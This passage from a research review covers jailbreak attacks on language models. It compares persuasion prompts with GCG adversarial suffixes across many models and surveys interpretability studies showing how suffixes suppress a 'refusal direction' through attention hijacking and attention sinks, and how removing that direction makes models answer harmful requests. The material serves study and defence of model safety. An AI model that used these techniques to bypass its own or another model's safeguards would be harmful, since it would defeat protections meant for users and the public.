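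In a second experiment, the team tested 50 requests on five models. For each request they tried all 40 techniques, up to ten times each, and stopped at the first success. At least one prompt succeeded for 92% or more of the requests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This figure allows up to 400 attempts per request, so it is a poor measure of how well any one prompt works. Some rewrites also appear to ask for less than the original request, such as a general explanation instead of instructions. A model might answer the milder request without being persuaded of anything, though the strict grading should have excluded many such cases.

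With three passes instead of ten, Zeng and colleagues could compare persuasion with GCG:

| Share of requests answered | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 68% | 86% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 16% | 86% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

The team suspected that OpenAI had strengthened GPT-4 against GCG after Zou and colleagues published it. They also suggested that a more capable model may be easier to persuade because it understands the appeal better. That would fit an attack that works through meaning, but after three passes, persuasion had succeeded on only one more request out of 50 with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5. Uneven transfer alone can't distinguish suffixes from persuasion, because persuasion also failed completely on both Claude models, which could certainly read the prompts.

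Random edits to the prompt distinguish suffixes from persuasion more clearly. Zeng and colleagues took their successful persuasive prompts and applied the random edits that Robey and colleagues had devised. Before the edits, 92% to 94% of requests got a harmful answer. After random insertions, 86% to 92% still did, depending on the model.

The success rate fell more when another model paraphrased the persuasive prompts, to 34% on Llama 2, 58% on GPT-3.5 and 60% on GPT-4. Even if these prompts work through their content, a paraphrase could weaken them by toning down an emotional appeal or dropping a detail that made a false story convincing. Zeng and colleagues had also started from prompts that happened to succeed, and some of those would fail on a second attempt even with a faithful rewording.

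The audit by Pratap and colleagues found semantic jailbreaks even more robust. Across its six models, the average success rate was 13.3% without a defence, 16.0% when the defence reworded each prompt seven ways and took a majority vote, and 15.2% when it changed characters at random. However, four of the models refused every prompt even without a defence, so nearly all the evidence comes from the other two, Phi-4 and Granite 4.1.

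One of those two, Phi-4, became easier to attack when the team scrambled its prompts. The attack success rate rose from 24% to 38%, perhaps because the noise disturbed the surface cues that triggered refusal. Pratap and colleagues report the increase as statistically significant (p ≈ 0.03), but they made 30 comparisons without correcting for multiple testing, and among that many, a result like this would appear by chance fairly often.

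### Changing the claim and keeping the wording

Even a robust prompt may succeed because of its length or polite tone rather than its persuasion. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) therefore paired each persuasive prompt with a control of similar length, tone and context. They tested seven principles of persuasion that psychologists have studied in people: authority, commitment, liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof and unity. They asked GPT-4o mini either to insult the user or to explain how to make the anaesthetic lidocaine, both mild requests that it often refused. They ran 1,000 conversations for each combination of principle, request and prompt type (persuasive or control), or 28,000 in total.

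Compliance averaged 33.3% with the control prompts and 72.0% with the persuasive ones. The authority condition is the clearest example, because its two prompts shared most of their wording. In both, the user said that someone had promised the model would help. That person was a man who knew nothing about AI in the control prompt and a world-famous AI developer in the persuasive one. Compliance with the insult request rose from 32% to 72%, and with the drug request from 5% to 95%.

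Zeng and colleagues' persuasive prompts still worked when their spelling changed, but changing the meaning of Meincke and colleagues' prompts removed much of their effect. The experiments used different models and prompts, but together their results fit what one would expect of an attack that works through content. Suffixes stop working when their spelling changes. Researchers can hardly test the effect of changing their meaning, because nobody knows what it would mean to change a suffix's claim and keep its wording.

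Some of the measured effects may come from a particular wording rather than from a persuasion principle, because GPT-4o mini was evidently very sensitive to context that made no attempt to persuade it. The seven control prompts all asked for the same drug synthesis in different harmless contexts, and compliance ranged from 0.7% to 99.9%. The control for liking was at 99.9%, which left flattery almost no room to increase compliance. Meincke and colleagues accept that small variations might work less well. When they added three more insults and two more drugs, the average effect fell from 39 percentage points to 28.

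A model can also respond to what a prompt means without responding to reasons. An expert's supposed approval is a poor reason to provide a drug synthesis, and nothing in the prompt gave the model grounds to believe the claim. Meincke and colleagues suggest that training text contains many passages in which someone's credentials come just before someone else's agreement, and that the model learned this pattern. On this account, the model must understand enough to recognise an expert, but it may never weigh whether the expert's approval justifies the answer. People also defer to credentials without much thought, and courts still hold that they acted for themselves.

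### Suffixes that read like sentences

The division between the two families has exceptions. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, the search became less successful when it also had to keep the text probable. But *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) describes optimised strings with lower perplexity than natural prompts. The search therefore usually produces gibberish, but an attack can work without it.

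Low perplexity doesn't guarantee that a string makes sense. The same word repeated fifty times is easy to predict but tells the reader very little. A fluent string, like a persuasive prompt, has to still succeed when reworded before anyone can say that it works because of its meaning.

Suffixes that contain recognisable instructions are harder to classify. Robey and colleagues' example includes bits of English that seem to be about how to write the reply. If these worked as ordinary instructions, they should still work after a few typing errors, as the persuasive prompts did. Most suffixes in the experiment stopped working after such errors, which suggests that the readable parts are seldom enough on their own.

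Kumarappan and Mehrotra's average curve levels off above zero, however, so a few suffixes may keep working after heavy editing. Researchers could look among these for strings that act as badly written instructions, after ruling out grading errors.

### How current models stand

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, by Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), is the broadest recent comparison. It tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, first unaltered and then inside known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.1% to 18.7%. Much of the increase came from the three smallest models, where it averaged about 21 percentage points. Three of the five large models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe replies to the jailbreaks than to the unaltered requests.

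Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe replies 35.7% of the time, and attacks that specified a structured format for the answer did so 32.8% of the time. Encoding the request, altering its surface form or telling the model to ignore its rules had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%, barely above the rate with no attack. This fits the view that jailbreaks offering a pretext now work better than those that only change how a request looks. MLCommons does not disclose the individual attacks, so outsiders can't tell whether they included GCG suffixes.

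The grading was also unreliable. When Maple and colleagues checked their automated judge against human labels, it had marked 37.9% of the safe replies as unsafe. That error rate can't apply to the whole benchmark, because every published total would then be much higher, but small differences between categories still deserve little trust.

A good score on single prompts can also mislead. Pratap and colleagues tested six models, four of which refused all 100 semantic jailbreaks. When the attacker split the request into innocent-looking steps, those four gave way in 5% to 76% of conversations. DeepSeek-R1 was the one at 76%, the highest rate of all six models.

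The evidence on suffixes is more limited for closed models. The low rates for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 come from suffixes made for a different model, and newer versions have since replaced both. An attacker who could run the search on a closed model's own weights might do much better. Outsiders can't test this, so low transfer rates don't show how well a closed model would resist a suffix made for it.

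### Does reasoning before the reply help?

Many models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which may help against suffixes in particular. GCG targets the first few words of a reply, and a model that reasons first can identify the request as harmful before it starts its answer. Persuasion could still work, because once a model accepts a false premise, correct reasoning can lead it to the wrong decision.

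*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) offers some support. Under GCG, a model trained on examples containing reasoning was safer than one trained by reinforcement learning without reasoning. Under PAIR, the second model was safer. Because the training methods also differed, the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning. The paper also describes GCG attacks aimed at the reasoning itself, which could leave a model's reasoning disconnected without preventing a safe final answer.

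Results from other comparisons are inconsistent. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) compared a group of reasoning models with a group of non-reasoning models. *Large language models' complicit responses to illicit instructions across socio-legal contexts* measured how often models helped with plainly worded illegal requests, testing two of them with reasoning on and off. The table gives the share of attempts in which the attack succeeded or the model helped.

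| Models compared | Input | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B and its "Thinking" version | Suffixes from a smaller Qwen model | 24.4–29.6% | 21.7–22.3% |
| Two groups of models | Prompts that another model refines in branches | 31% | 63% |
| Two groups of models | Role-play as a model without rules | 37.6% | 41.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Illegal requests, US law | 42.0% | 32.2% |
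| Qwen3-8B | Illegal requests, US law | 50.4% | 55.7% |

The last two rows are the cleanest comparisons because only the reasoning changed, but they give opposite results and involve no attack. On suffixes, the Qwen result shows a small benefit from reasoning, but *Weakest Link in the Chain* found that odd text at the end of a prompt worked much better against the reasoning models it tested. Its explanation is that those models may treat the odd text as relevant context, while a simpler model ignores it. On this evidence, the expected advantage of reasoning against suffixes is modest at best.

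Results for social pressure are a little clearer. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) pressured nine reasoning models over several turns. Most did significantly better than ordinary models, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine. Self-doubt and going along with the user accounted for half of the failures.

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, repeated their persuasion experiment on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning on. Across 126,000 conversations, again with matched controls, they asked how to synthesise six regulated substances. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose in all 21 pairings of model and persuasion principle, and the increase was statistically significant in 19. Commitment,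 which meant getting help with an easier request first, had the largest effect, raising compliance from 47% to 83%.

The baseline of 35% overstates how readily these models help with drug synthesis in general, because the team chose substances that the models neither always refused nor always explained. Reasoning may partly explain why the effect fell from 39 points in the first study to 16 in the newer one. But the newer study also used different models and harder requests, and it did not test the models with reasoning off.

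In their reasoning, the models sometimes identified the tactic, and one wrote that the user was "trying to butter me up". A model can recognise and describe an attempt at persuasion, and may then discount it, as people do with a salesman's compliments. A typical suffix contains no such tactic to describe, although a model could still notice that the text is odd.

### What replies leave open

Suppose a model refuses a request, then answers it when a suffix is added. The suffix may have kept the model from representing the request as harmful. The model may have represented the harm, but without this leading to a refusal. Or the suffix may have shifted the activations as a clear instruction to comply would. All three explanations are compatible with a suffix that is an improbable string, stops working when edited, and rarely works on other models.

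Persuasion is similarly hard to explain from behaviour alone. A famous name might change how the model represents the request, or it might only make an agreeable first word more likely. Asking the model why it complied wouldn't tell us which, because we wouldn't know what caused its explanation either.

Even a failed attack can be hard to interpret. Maple and colleagues could not say why three large models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack. The models might have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to make sense of the altered prompts, and either could have led to the same harmless reply.

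## The refusal direction and how a suffix suppresses it

To find out how a suffix stops a refusal, researchers need to measure refusal inside the network before the reply begins. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues provided the measure that most later studies build on. They reported that refusal in 13 open chat models depended on a single direction in activation space, and that an adversarial suffix suppressed this direction in a small model.

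### How to find the direction

A list of three numbers marks a point in three-dimensional space. An activation in a real model is a list of thousands of numbers, so it marks a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is an arrow in that space. Many researchers think models represent concepts as directions, and that an activation expresses a concept more strongly the further it lies along that concept's direction.

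Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded the activations at the chat-template tokens. At a given layer and token, they computed

r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

where μ is the average activation over a set of requests. Averaging cancels most of what is particular to one request, such as whether it concerns burglary or malware, and leaves what separates the two sets.

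Each combination of layer and template token gives its own candidate r. The team compared the candidates on separate requests and kept the one whose removal most reduced refusals. It also had to cause refusals when added, and removing it had to leave the model's behaviour on harmless requests nearly unchanged. They excluded the last layers because a direction close to the output might only make a word like "I" likely, and many refusals begin with that word.

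The formula doesn't establish what r represents. If the harmful requests also differ from the harmless ones in subject or phrasing, r will include those differences too.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model's activations have only three numbers, which average (3.2, 3.9, 1.1) on harmful requests and (0.2, −0.1, 1.1) on harmless ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives r = (3, 4, 0). Its length is 5, and dividing by 5 gives the unit vector r̂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which points the same way but has length 1.

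For any activation x, the dot product x · r̂ is the amount of x that lies along the refusal direction. Dividing it by the length of x gives the cosine similarity, which is 1 if x points exactly along the direction and 0 if it is at right angles to it. For x = (3, 4, 1), the dot product is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5 and the length is about 5.10, so the cosine is 0.98 and the activation looks like the harmful average. For x = (1, −0.5, 2), the dot product is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and the length is about 2.29, so the cosine is 0.09 and the activation doesn't look like that average.

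To remove the direction, researchers subtract the part of the activation that lies along it:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

This turns (3, 4, 1) into (0, 0, 1) and leaves the third number alone. To add the direction, they add r itself.

| Invented activation | Amount along r̂ | Cosine with r̂ |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 1) | 5 | 0.98 |
| (3, 4, 1) after removing the direction | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −0.5, 2) | 0.2 | 0.09 |
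| (1, −0.5, 2) after adding r | 5.2 | 0.92 |
| (3, 4, 12) | 5 | 0.38 |

The last row shows a weakness of the cosine. The activation (3, 4, 12) has the same component along the refusal direction as (3, 4, 1), but its cosine is much lower because it also has a large component in another direction. A suffix could therefore lower the cosine by adding unrelated activity, without reducing the refusal signal.

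### Removing and adding the direction

Arditi and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests to each of 13 models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models normally refused nearly all of the requests. When the team removed the refusal direction at every layer and token, refusal rates fell sharply and the models produced harmful answers.

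The team then added r at a single layer while the models processed 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse them. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not help because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The edit caused the refusal, but the model still produced a safety reason for it. A model's stated reason for refusing is therefore weak evidence of what made it refuse.

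Removing the direction did little damage to other abilities. Llama 3 70B's score fell from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 91.2% to 90.8% on a set of school mathematics problems. Scores fell more consistently on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Its questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to subjects models refuse to discuss.

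A model can therefore lose nearly all of its refusals and keep the competence it needs to answer, whereas a person having a convulsion usually loses both restraint and competence. Kingston's account of the drug is the closer comparison from medicine and law, because he said it had removed a restraint and left him able to act.

Setting the component along the refusal direction to zero is still an artificial change. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) saw models perform noticeably worse after this change in some small early tests, possibly because the component isn't zero on harmless requests either. They avoided the problem by setting the component to its average on harmless requests.

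### What one suffix did

For their suffix study, Arditi and colleagues used the smallest of the 13 models, Qwen 1.8B Chat, and one adversarial suffix that worked on it. They took 128 harmful requests that the model refused and ran each one alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a new random string of the same length. The random string controlled for the effect of putting any nonsense after a request. They also ran 128 harmless requests for comparison.

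"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" measured the cosine similarity between the model's activation and the refusal direction at the last token before the reply. The similarity was high for harmful requests and stayed high when a random string was appended. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless requests. Nonsense alone therefore doesn't have this effect, which fits the behavioural finding that changing a few characters can disable a suffix.

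To find which parts of the network were responsible, the team then measured how much each attention head added to the residual stream along the refusal direction. They picked the eight heads that added most when the model read a harmful request. Those heads added far less when the request was followed by the adversarial suffix.

The adversarial suffix also shifted the heads' attention. Without a suffix, they attended mostly to the request, which contains the harmful content. With the adversarial suffix, they attended more to the suffix and less to the request than when the suffix was a random string. The team described this as the suffix "hijacking" the heads' attention.

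This gives a plausible sequence of events. The heads that normally carry information about the harmful request to the end of the prompt attend to the suffix instead, so they add little along the refusal direction, and the model doesn't refuse. But the study only observed these changes occurring together. Showing that one caused the next requires experiments that cut the suffix's influence.

Arditi and colleagues say that their analysis covers a single model and a single suffix and is not a full account of how suffixes work. The choice of model may also matter. Qwen 1.8B Chat learned to refuse from example replies, and Meade and colleagues found that models trained this way were much easier to break than those with preference training.

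"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" names the direction for its effect and says it could equally represent "harm" or "danger". This matters for the comparison with a seizure. If the direction represents harm, the suffix kept the model from registering what was wrong with the request. If it represents only the decision to refuse, the model may have registered the harm and answered anyway. Later researchers have looked for a separate harmfulness direction to settle this.

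### The same measurement on 40,000 suffixes

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied many suffixes instead of one. They used GCG to find 10,000 suffixes for each of four models: Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B. They then tried each suffix on requests it was not made for, which gave 990,000 suffix-request pairs per model.

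For every combination, they measured two changes in the activation at the end of the request. The push is how much the suffix reduced the activation's component along the refusal direction. It is calculated with a dot product, so unrelated activity elsewhere can't produce it. The sideways shift is how far the suffix moved the activation at right angles to the refusal direction.

A larger push was associated with a higher chance of success in all four models. When the push was one standard deviation larger, the odds of success were about 3.6 times as high in Llama 3.2 and about 35 times as high in Llama 2, with the other two models in between. The three most successful suffixes for each model strongly suppressed the refusal direction, while the three least successful hardly changed it.

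When the team put all the measurements into one statistical model, the push remained the most important property of a suffix. The sideways shift had a much smaller effect, and was associated with more success in Qwen and Llama 3.2 but less in Vicuna and Llama 2. The request also mattered, especially in Vicuna, where a suffix was much less likely to work on a request that already lay far along the refusal direction. Similarity between the new request and the one the suffix was made for had little effect.

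These results make it unlikely that the original suffix was a fluke, but they are correlations. The activation is measured just before the reply, when it may already reflect whether the model will refuse, so a strong link between the push and the outcome is partly to be expected. The link was weaker in Llama 3.2, where the measurements accounted for about 19% of the variation in success, compared with 69% in Qwen.

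Yu and colleagues had already used three models to compare GCG with three other attacks: PAIR's persuasive prompts, a genetic algorithm called AutoDAN, and a set of human-written templates. All four moved activations away from the refusal direction by much more than chance would explain. When the team restored the activations along that direction to their usual level for harmful requests, all four attacks became far less successful.

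We therefore can't tell from a drop in activation along the refusal direction whether a suffix or persuasion caused it. A person having a seizure and a person who has changed their mind may both fail to refuse, and measuring only the refusal would give the same result for both. Any difference must lie earlier, in what suppressed the direction.

### Harm features and refusal features

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) studied some of those earlier steps. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a list of many thousands. Each feature has its own direction, and researchers infer what the feature represents from the texts that activate it most.

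The team studied Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of seven categories of harm, they collected features that lay close to the refusal direction and strongly affected refusal. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category. Suppressing these shared features reduced refusals more than suppressing the category-specific ones did, so the team called the shared ones refusal features and the category-specific ones harm features.

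They then tested whether the harm features activate the refusal features. Suppressing the harm features cut the refusal features' activity by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing a random set 100 times as large cut it by only 5% and 19%. The refusal features were most active at the chat-template tokens, while harm features often responded to particular words in the request. On this account, a word like "bomb" activates harm features, which activate refusal features a little later in the prompt.

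Jailbreaks acted mainly on the refusal features. The team compared blunt harmful requests with fluent, disguised versions. Successful disguises reduced the activity of the refusal features by 73% in Gemma and 40% in Llama, compared with 18% and 10% for failed ones. The successful disguises reduced the activity of the harm features less, by 49% in Gemma and 10% in Llama.

The study provides little evidence about gibberish suffixes, because GCG did not work on either model. The team instead used suffixes from another method, which contained readable phrases presenting the request as fiction or satire. Adding one of these suffixes reduced the refusal features' activity by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama, so a suffix can suppress refusal through ordinary content.

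The labels also call for some caution because Yeo and colleagues sorted the features by how widely they were shared, not by what they represent. A general feature for danger would appear in all seven categories and so count as a refusal feature.

### One direction or several?

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) made the main case against a single refusal direction. They searched for directions by their effects instead of averaging activations. They started with a random direction and adjusted it until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and removing it made the model answer harmful ones, with as little effect as possible on ordinary replies.

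In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, the search found whole regions of such directions, which the team calls cones. A two-dimensional cone contains every mixture

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂, with λ₁ and λ₂ at least 0

of two arrows b₁ and b₂ at right angles, apart from the mixture in which both λs are zero. The team found cones with up to five dimensions. Larger models seemed to support larger cones, but in the bigger cones many of the directions worked poorly.

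A cone doesn't prove that a model has several separate mechanisms for refusal. In the invented example, removing (0.6, 0.8, 0) doesn't change the amount along (0, 0, 1), because the two are at right angles. But in a real network, each layer computes with the results of earlier ones, and Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one direction weakened another at right angles to it in later layers. Their stricter test requires that removing either direction leave the other's cosine with the activation unchanged at every layer they checked. Several directions passed, although each new one controlled refusal less well than those before it. An adversarial suffix could also suppress one of these independent directions, so input text can affect them.

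This is good evidence that several directions can control refusal, but weaker evidence that models normally use them all, because a search for directions with a given effect may find some that ordinary prompts seldom activate. The team also tuned every direction towards the same target replies, which they had generated using the original averaged direction. *SOM Directions are Better than One*, from 2025, finds several directions differently, by grouping harmful requests into clusters and deriving one direction from each.

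The more direct challenge is that removing a single direction no longer works in some models. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) applied the original difference between averages to newer models and counted how many harmful requests they answered.

| Model | Answered normally | Answered without the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1% | 65% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 20% | 80% |
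| Qwen 3 4B | 2% | 51% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0% | 7% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0% | 6% |

Removing more directions weakened refusal further, but the 14B model still refused most requests. Winninger concludes that refusal in large reasoning models occupies several dimensions. Size alone can't explain this, since Arditi and colleagues had succeeded on an older Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. The Qwen 3 models reason before they reply, and Winninger took the direction from activations at the end of the request. If a model then reasons for thousands of tokens, the refusal may form during that reasoning, which the measurement didn't cover.

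The extra directions also behaved differently from the main one. Adding the main direction to Qwen 3 8B made it refuse harmless requests. Adding the second caused a few refusals and then turned the output into nonsense, while adding the third or fourth had almost no effect. Winninger warns that the grading of replies is unreliable and that changing the grading model's instructions can change the scores.

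Results also differ between model families. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, from 2026, reports that removing one direction reduced refusal of harmful requests from 57.5% to zero in an OLMo model and from 100% to zero in a Qwen model. In a Llama model, refusal fell only from 90% to 47.5%.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of crime and hate speech, of questions with missing information, and of requests that treat the model as human. The cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, so they overlapped but were clearly different.

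Adding almost any of these directions made the model refuse harmful and harmless requests alike, but the wording of the refusals differed. One direction made the model say that it was not human, another produced short expressions of confusion, and others led to moral judgments or warnings about the law. Using sparse autoencoders, the team found a core of features common to all 11 kinds and a larger set specific to one or a few. A single direction could then work as a general control because it shifts the common core.

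Removing directions had less uniform effects than adding them. Without the safety direction, the model mostly stopped refusing on safety grounds, but it still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests in the groups unrelated to safety. The strength of the edits may partly explain why adding directions looked more uniform, since a push strong enough to make a model refuse nearly everything will hide differences between directions.

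*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports a similar split in Gemma 2 9B. Suppressing one set of features reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% but left refusals of questions about the model itself at 100%. Suppressing another set reduced formal refusals of those questions to 35%, while the model still refused 95% of harmful requests. But most of the lost formal refusals became polite deflections, and the model revealed little more than before.

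The refusal direction may describe the model well just before its first word but poorly during the rest of the reply. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) examined replies whose opening words the researchers had supplied. The same model continued some of these replies and went back to refusing in others. The best single direction predicted the outcome with a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and a probe using the whole activation reached 0.85. No direction cleanly controlled the outcome. The sample was only 70 replies, but the situation resembles a successful suffix attack, which also leaves the model partway into an agreeable reply.

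For suffixes on small models, it is still useful to measure movement along the single refusal direction. Ball and colleagues found that this movement predicted a suffix's success far better than movement at right angles to it. In the larger reasoning models, we would learn much less from a drop along one direction, because removing that direction hardly affects whether they refuse.

### Why refusal is so concentrated

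*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) traces the single direction to the stock phrases that models learn for refusing. When every example refusal starts with the same word, training pushes the activations for very different harmful requests towards the same output, so the activations change in the same direction. More varied openings should spread these changes over more dimensions.

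Labunets measures the spread with a quantity called stable rank, which is 1 when all the changes lie along one line and grows as they spread out. For the first words of a set of refusals, it has a simple form:

stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that begin with the most common word)

In OLMo 2 1B, a small open model whose developers also released versions from each stage of training, the activations that separate refused requests from harmless ones had a stable rank of about 1 to 3, in a space of 2,048 dimensions. The stable rank is 1 if every refusal begins with "I" and 4 if the refusals are divided equally among four first words. The base version had no direction whose removal affected refusal, but one appeared after supervised fine-tuning.

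To test the explanation, Labunets trained the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different opening words. With more opening words, the changes spread over more dimensions and removing a single direction had less effect.

The experiment used one small model and harmless questions. But its result fits the finding by Zhang and colleagues that models learn a fixed refusal about as fast as any other fixed sentence. If both results hold for larger models, the single direction comes partly from repetitive training examples, and a model trained on more varied refusals might not have a single direction that a suffix could suppress so easily.

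## Intervention experiments: cutting and restoring the suffix's influence

A successful suffix lowers the activation along the refusal direction, but that correlation doesn't show which part of the computation causes the bypass. Ben-Tov and colleagues looked for the cause by blocking attention from the suffix and copying attention outputs between runs. They used 1,200 GCG suffixes and 741 harmful requests on Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, and checked their findings on two other open models.

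### Blocking the suffix

The suffix comes after the harmful request, and tokens can attend only to earlier tokens, so the suffix can't change the activations at the request. It can affect the reply directly or through the chat-template tokens.

Ben-Tov and colleagues used attention knockout to stop the template tokens from attending to the suffix. Attacks that had worked now nearly always failed, even though the suffix stayed in the prompt and the words of the reply could still attend to it.

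The team tested whether the suffix needs the template tokens only to produce the agreeable opening that GCG aims for. They supplied the opening themselves and blocked the suffix again. Most of the attacks still failed, so the opening alone was usually not enough.

The template tokens must therefore affect the reply beyond its first words. The knockout is compatible with two explanations. The tokens may carry something from the suffix that keeps the model complying, or, with the suffix blocked, they may again carry a refusal signal from the request, which makes the model refuse after it has begun to comply.

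### Copying the effect into a failed attack

The knockout shows that the route is necessary for most of these attacks. To test whether it is also sufficient, Ben-Tov and colleagues took 300 pairs of attacks, each with one success and one failure. They copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful run to the same tokens in the failed run. The failed attack then usually succeeded, although its prompt text had not changed.

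This intervention is narrow compared with a tonic-clonic seizure, which involves both sides of the brain. The team changed the information reaching a handful of tokens, and the model still wrote an organised answer.

The experiment doesn't show what the template tokens receive from the suffix. A suffix might prevent refusal by drawing attention away from the request or by adding something that favours compliance, and the copied outputs include both effects. To separate them, researchers would need to keep the suffix's share of the attention the same but replace what it contributes with something neutral.

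### How much the suffix supplies

Ben-Tov and colleagues also measured how much of a template token's input comes from the suffix. In any layer, the attention output at that token is a sum of contributions from earlier tokens, so it can be split into a part from the suffix and a part from everything else:

y = y(suffix) + y(rest)

The suffix's dominance score is the share of the total that it supplies, measured along the direction of the total:

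dominance = (y(suffix) · y) / (y · y)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the suffix contributes (9, 2) and the rest of the prompt, including the harmful request, contributes (1, −2). The total is (10, 0). The suffix scores 90/100, or 0.9, and the rest scores 10/100, or 0.1. The scores always add up to 1, so a higher score for the suffix means a lower score for the rest.

Ben-Tov and colleagues use "attention hijacking" to mean that the suffix supplies most of what the template tokens take in, and the request supplies less. GCG suffixes scored about 1.5 times as high on this as the other suffixes in the comparison.

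Hijacking also helps to explain why some suffixes work across many requests. Among the 1,200 suffixes, the more universal ones tended to have higher dominance scores, with a correlation of 0.55 on Gemma2-2B and 0.62 on a Qwen model. If the template tokens take in very little of the request, their activations should be much the same whether the request is about burglary or malware, so one suffix could work for both. The reply can still be about burglary because its tokens can attend to the request directly.

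A correlation of 0.55 leaves room for other influences, and it can't show that dominance makes a suffix universal. The team's defence tests more directly whether hijacking matters. It weakens the strongest attention links into the template tokens while the model runs, and it reduced the attack success rate from 60% to between 9% and 24%, with little loss of ordinary ability. The researchers chose the mix of successful and failed attacks in the sample, so the 60% doesn't measure how often such attacks normally succeed. The relative fall is more informative. The defence stopped between 60% and 85% of the attacks that would have worked.

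### Attention sinks

Models may give so much attention to a gibberish suffix partly because of a pattern they learn long before safety training. An attention head's weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to gather still has to put its attention somewhere. MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* explains that models put this unused attention on the first few tokens of a text, which are known as attention sinks. When developers dropped the oldest tokens of a long conversation to save memory, models began to produce nonsense. Keeping just the first four of those tokens prevented this.

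In a 2025 conference paper, Gu, Pang and colleagues found attention sinks across the language models they examined, even small ones, and traced the sinks to pre-training. Tokens without important meaning, such as punctuation marks and chat-template tokens, can also become sinks.

*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* (ICML 2026) found that the tokens of adversarial suffixes also tend to become attention sinks. Weakening the influence of these sinks reduced attack success by up to 84%, and strengthening it increased attack success. According to the study, this happens because the sink tokens shift the activations slightly away from the refusal direction at each layer, and these shifts add up.

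The 84% is the best result, not the average, but the pattern held across several models and kinds of suffix attack. These results also qualify the idea that suffixes only distract the model. An ordinary attention sink absorbs a head's attention with little effect on the output, whereas the suffix tokens' contribution worked against refusal. The tokens might do both at once, and a string can do either without making sense to a reader.

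### The heads that stop contributing

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, looked for the attention heads that attacks disable. They traced the refusal direction backwards through the layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to estimate how much each head contributed to it. They then compared harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and the same harmful requests inside a successful attack.

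Some heads, mostly in early layers, contributed strongly to refusal when the model read a plain harmful request but much less when it read the attack. Others, in the middle layers, contributed even more during the attack. The team estimated how much each piece of text contributed and found that the text added by the attack was responsible for the drop in the early heads.

Yin and colleagues suppressed eight of the early heads while the model processed harmful requests with no attack attached. The share of requests it answered rose from zero to more than 95%. Suppressing a few heads is therefore enough to remove refusal, which fits a narrow fault better than a general breakdown. Yin and colleagues add that real attacks may also work in other ways.

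The evidence comes from a mix of attacks, including GCG's gibberish suffixes, PAIR's persuasive prompts, a genetic algorithm and very long prompts full of examples. Of about 10,000 attempts, only 378 on Llama 2 and 176 on Llama 3 turned a refusal into a harmful answer, and the analysis is based on those.

### Where the suffix's signal forms

Attention can only move information that is already present at the suffix tokens. The feed-forward part (MLP) of each layer could produce that information before attention moves it.

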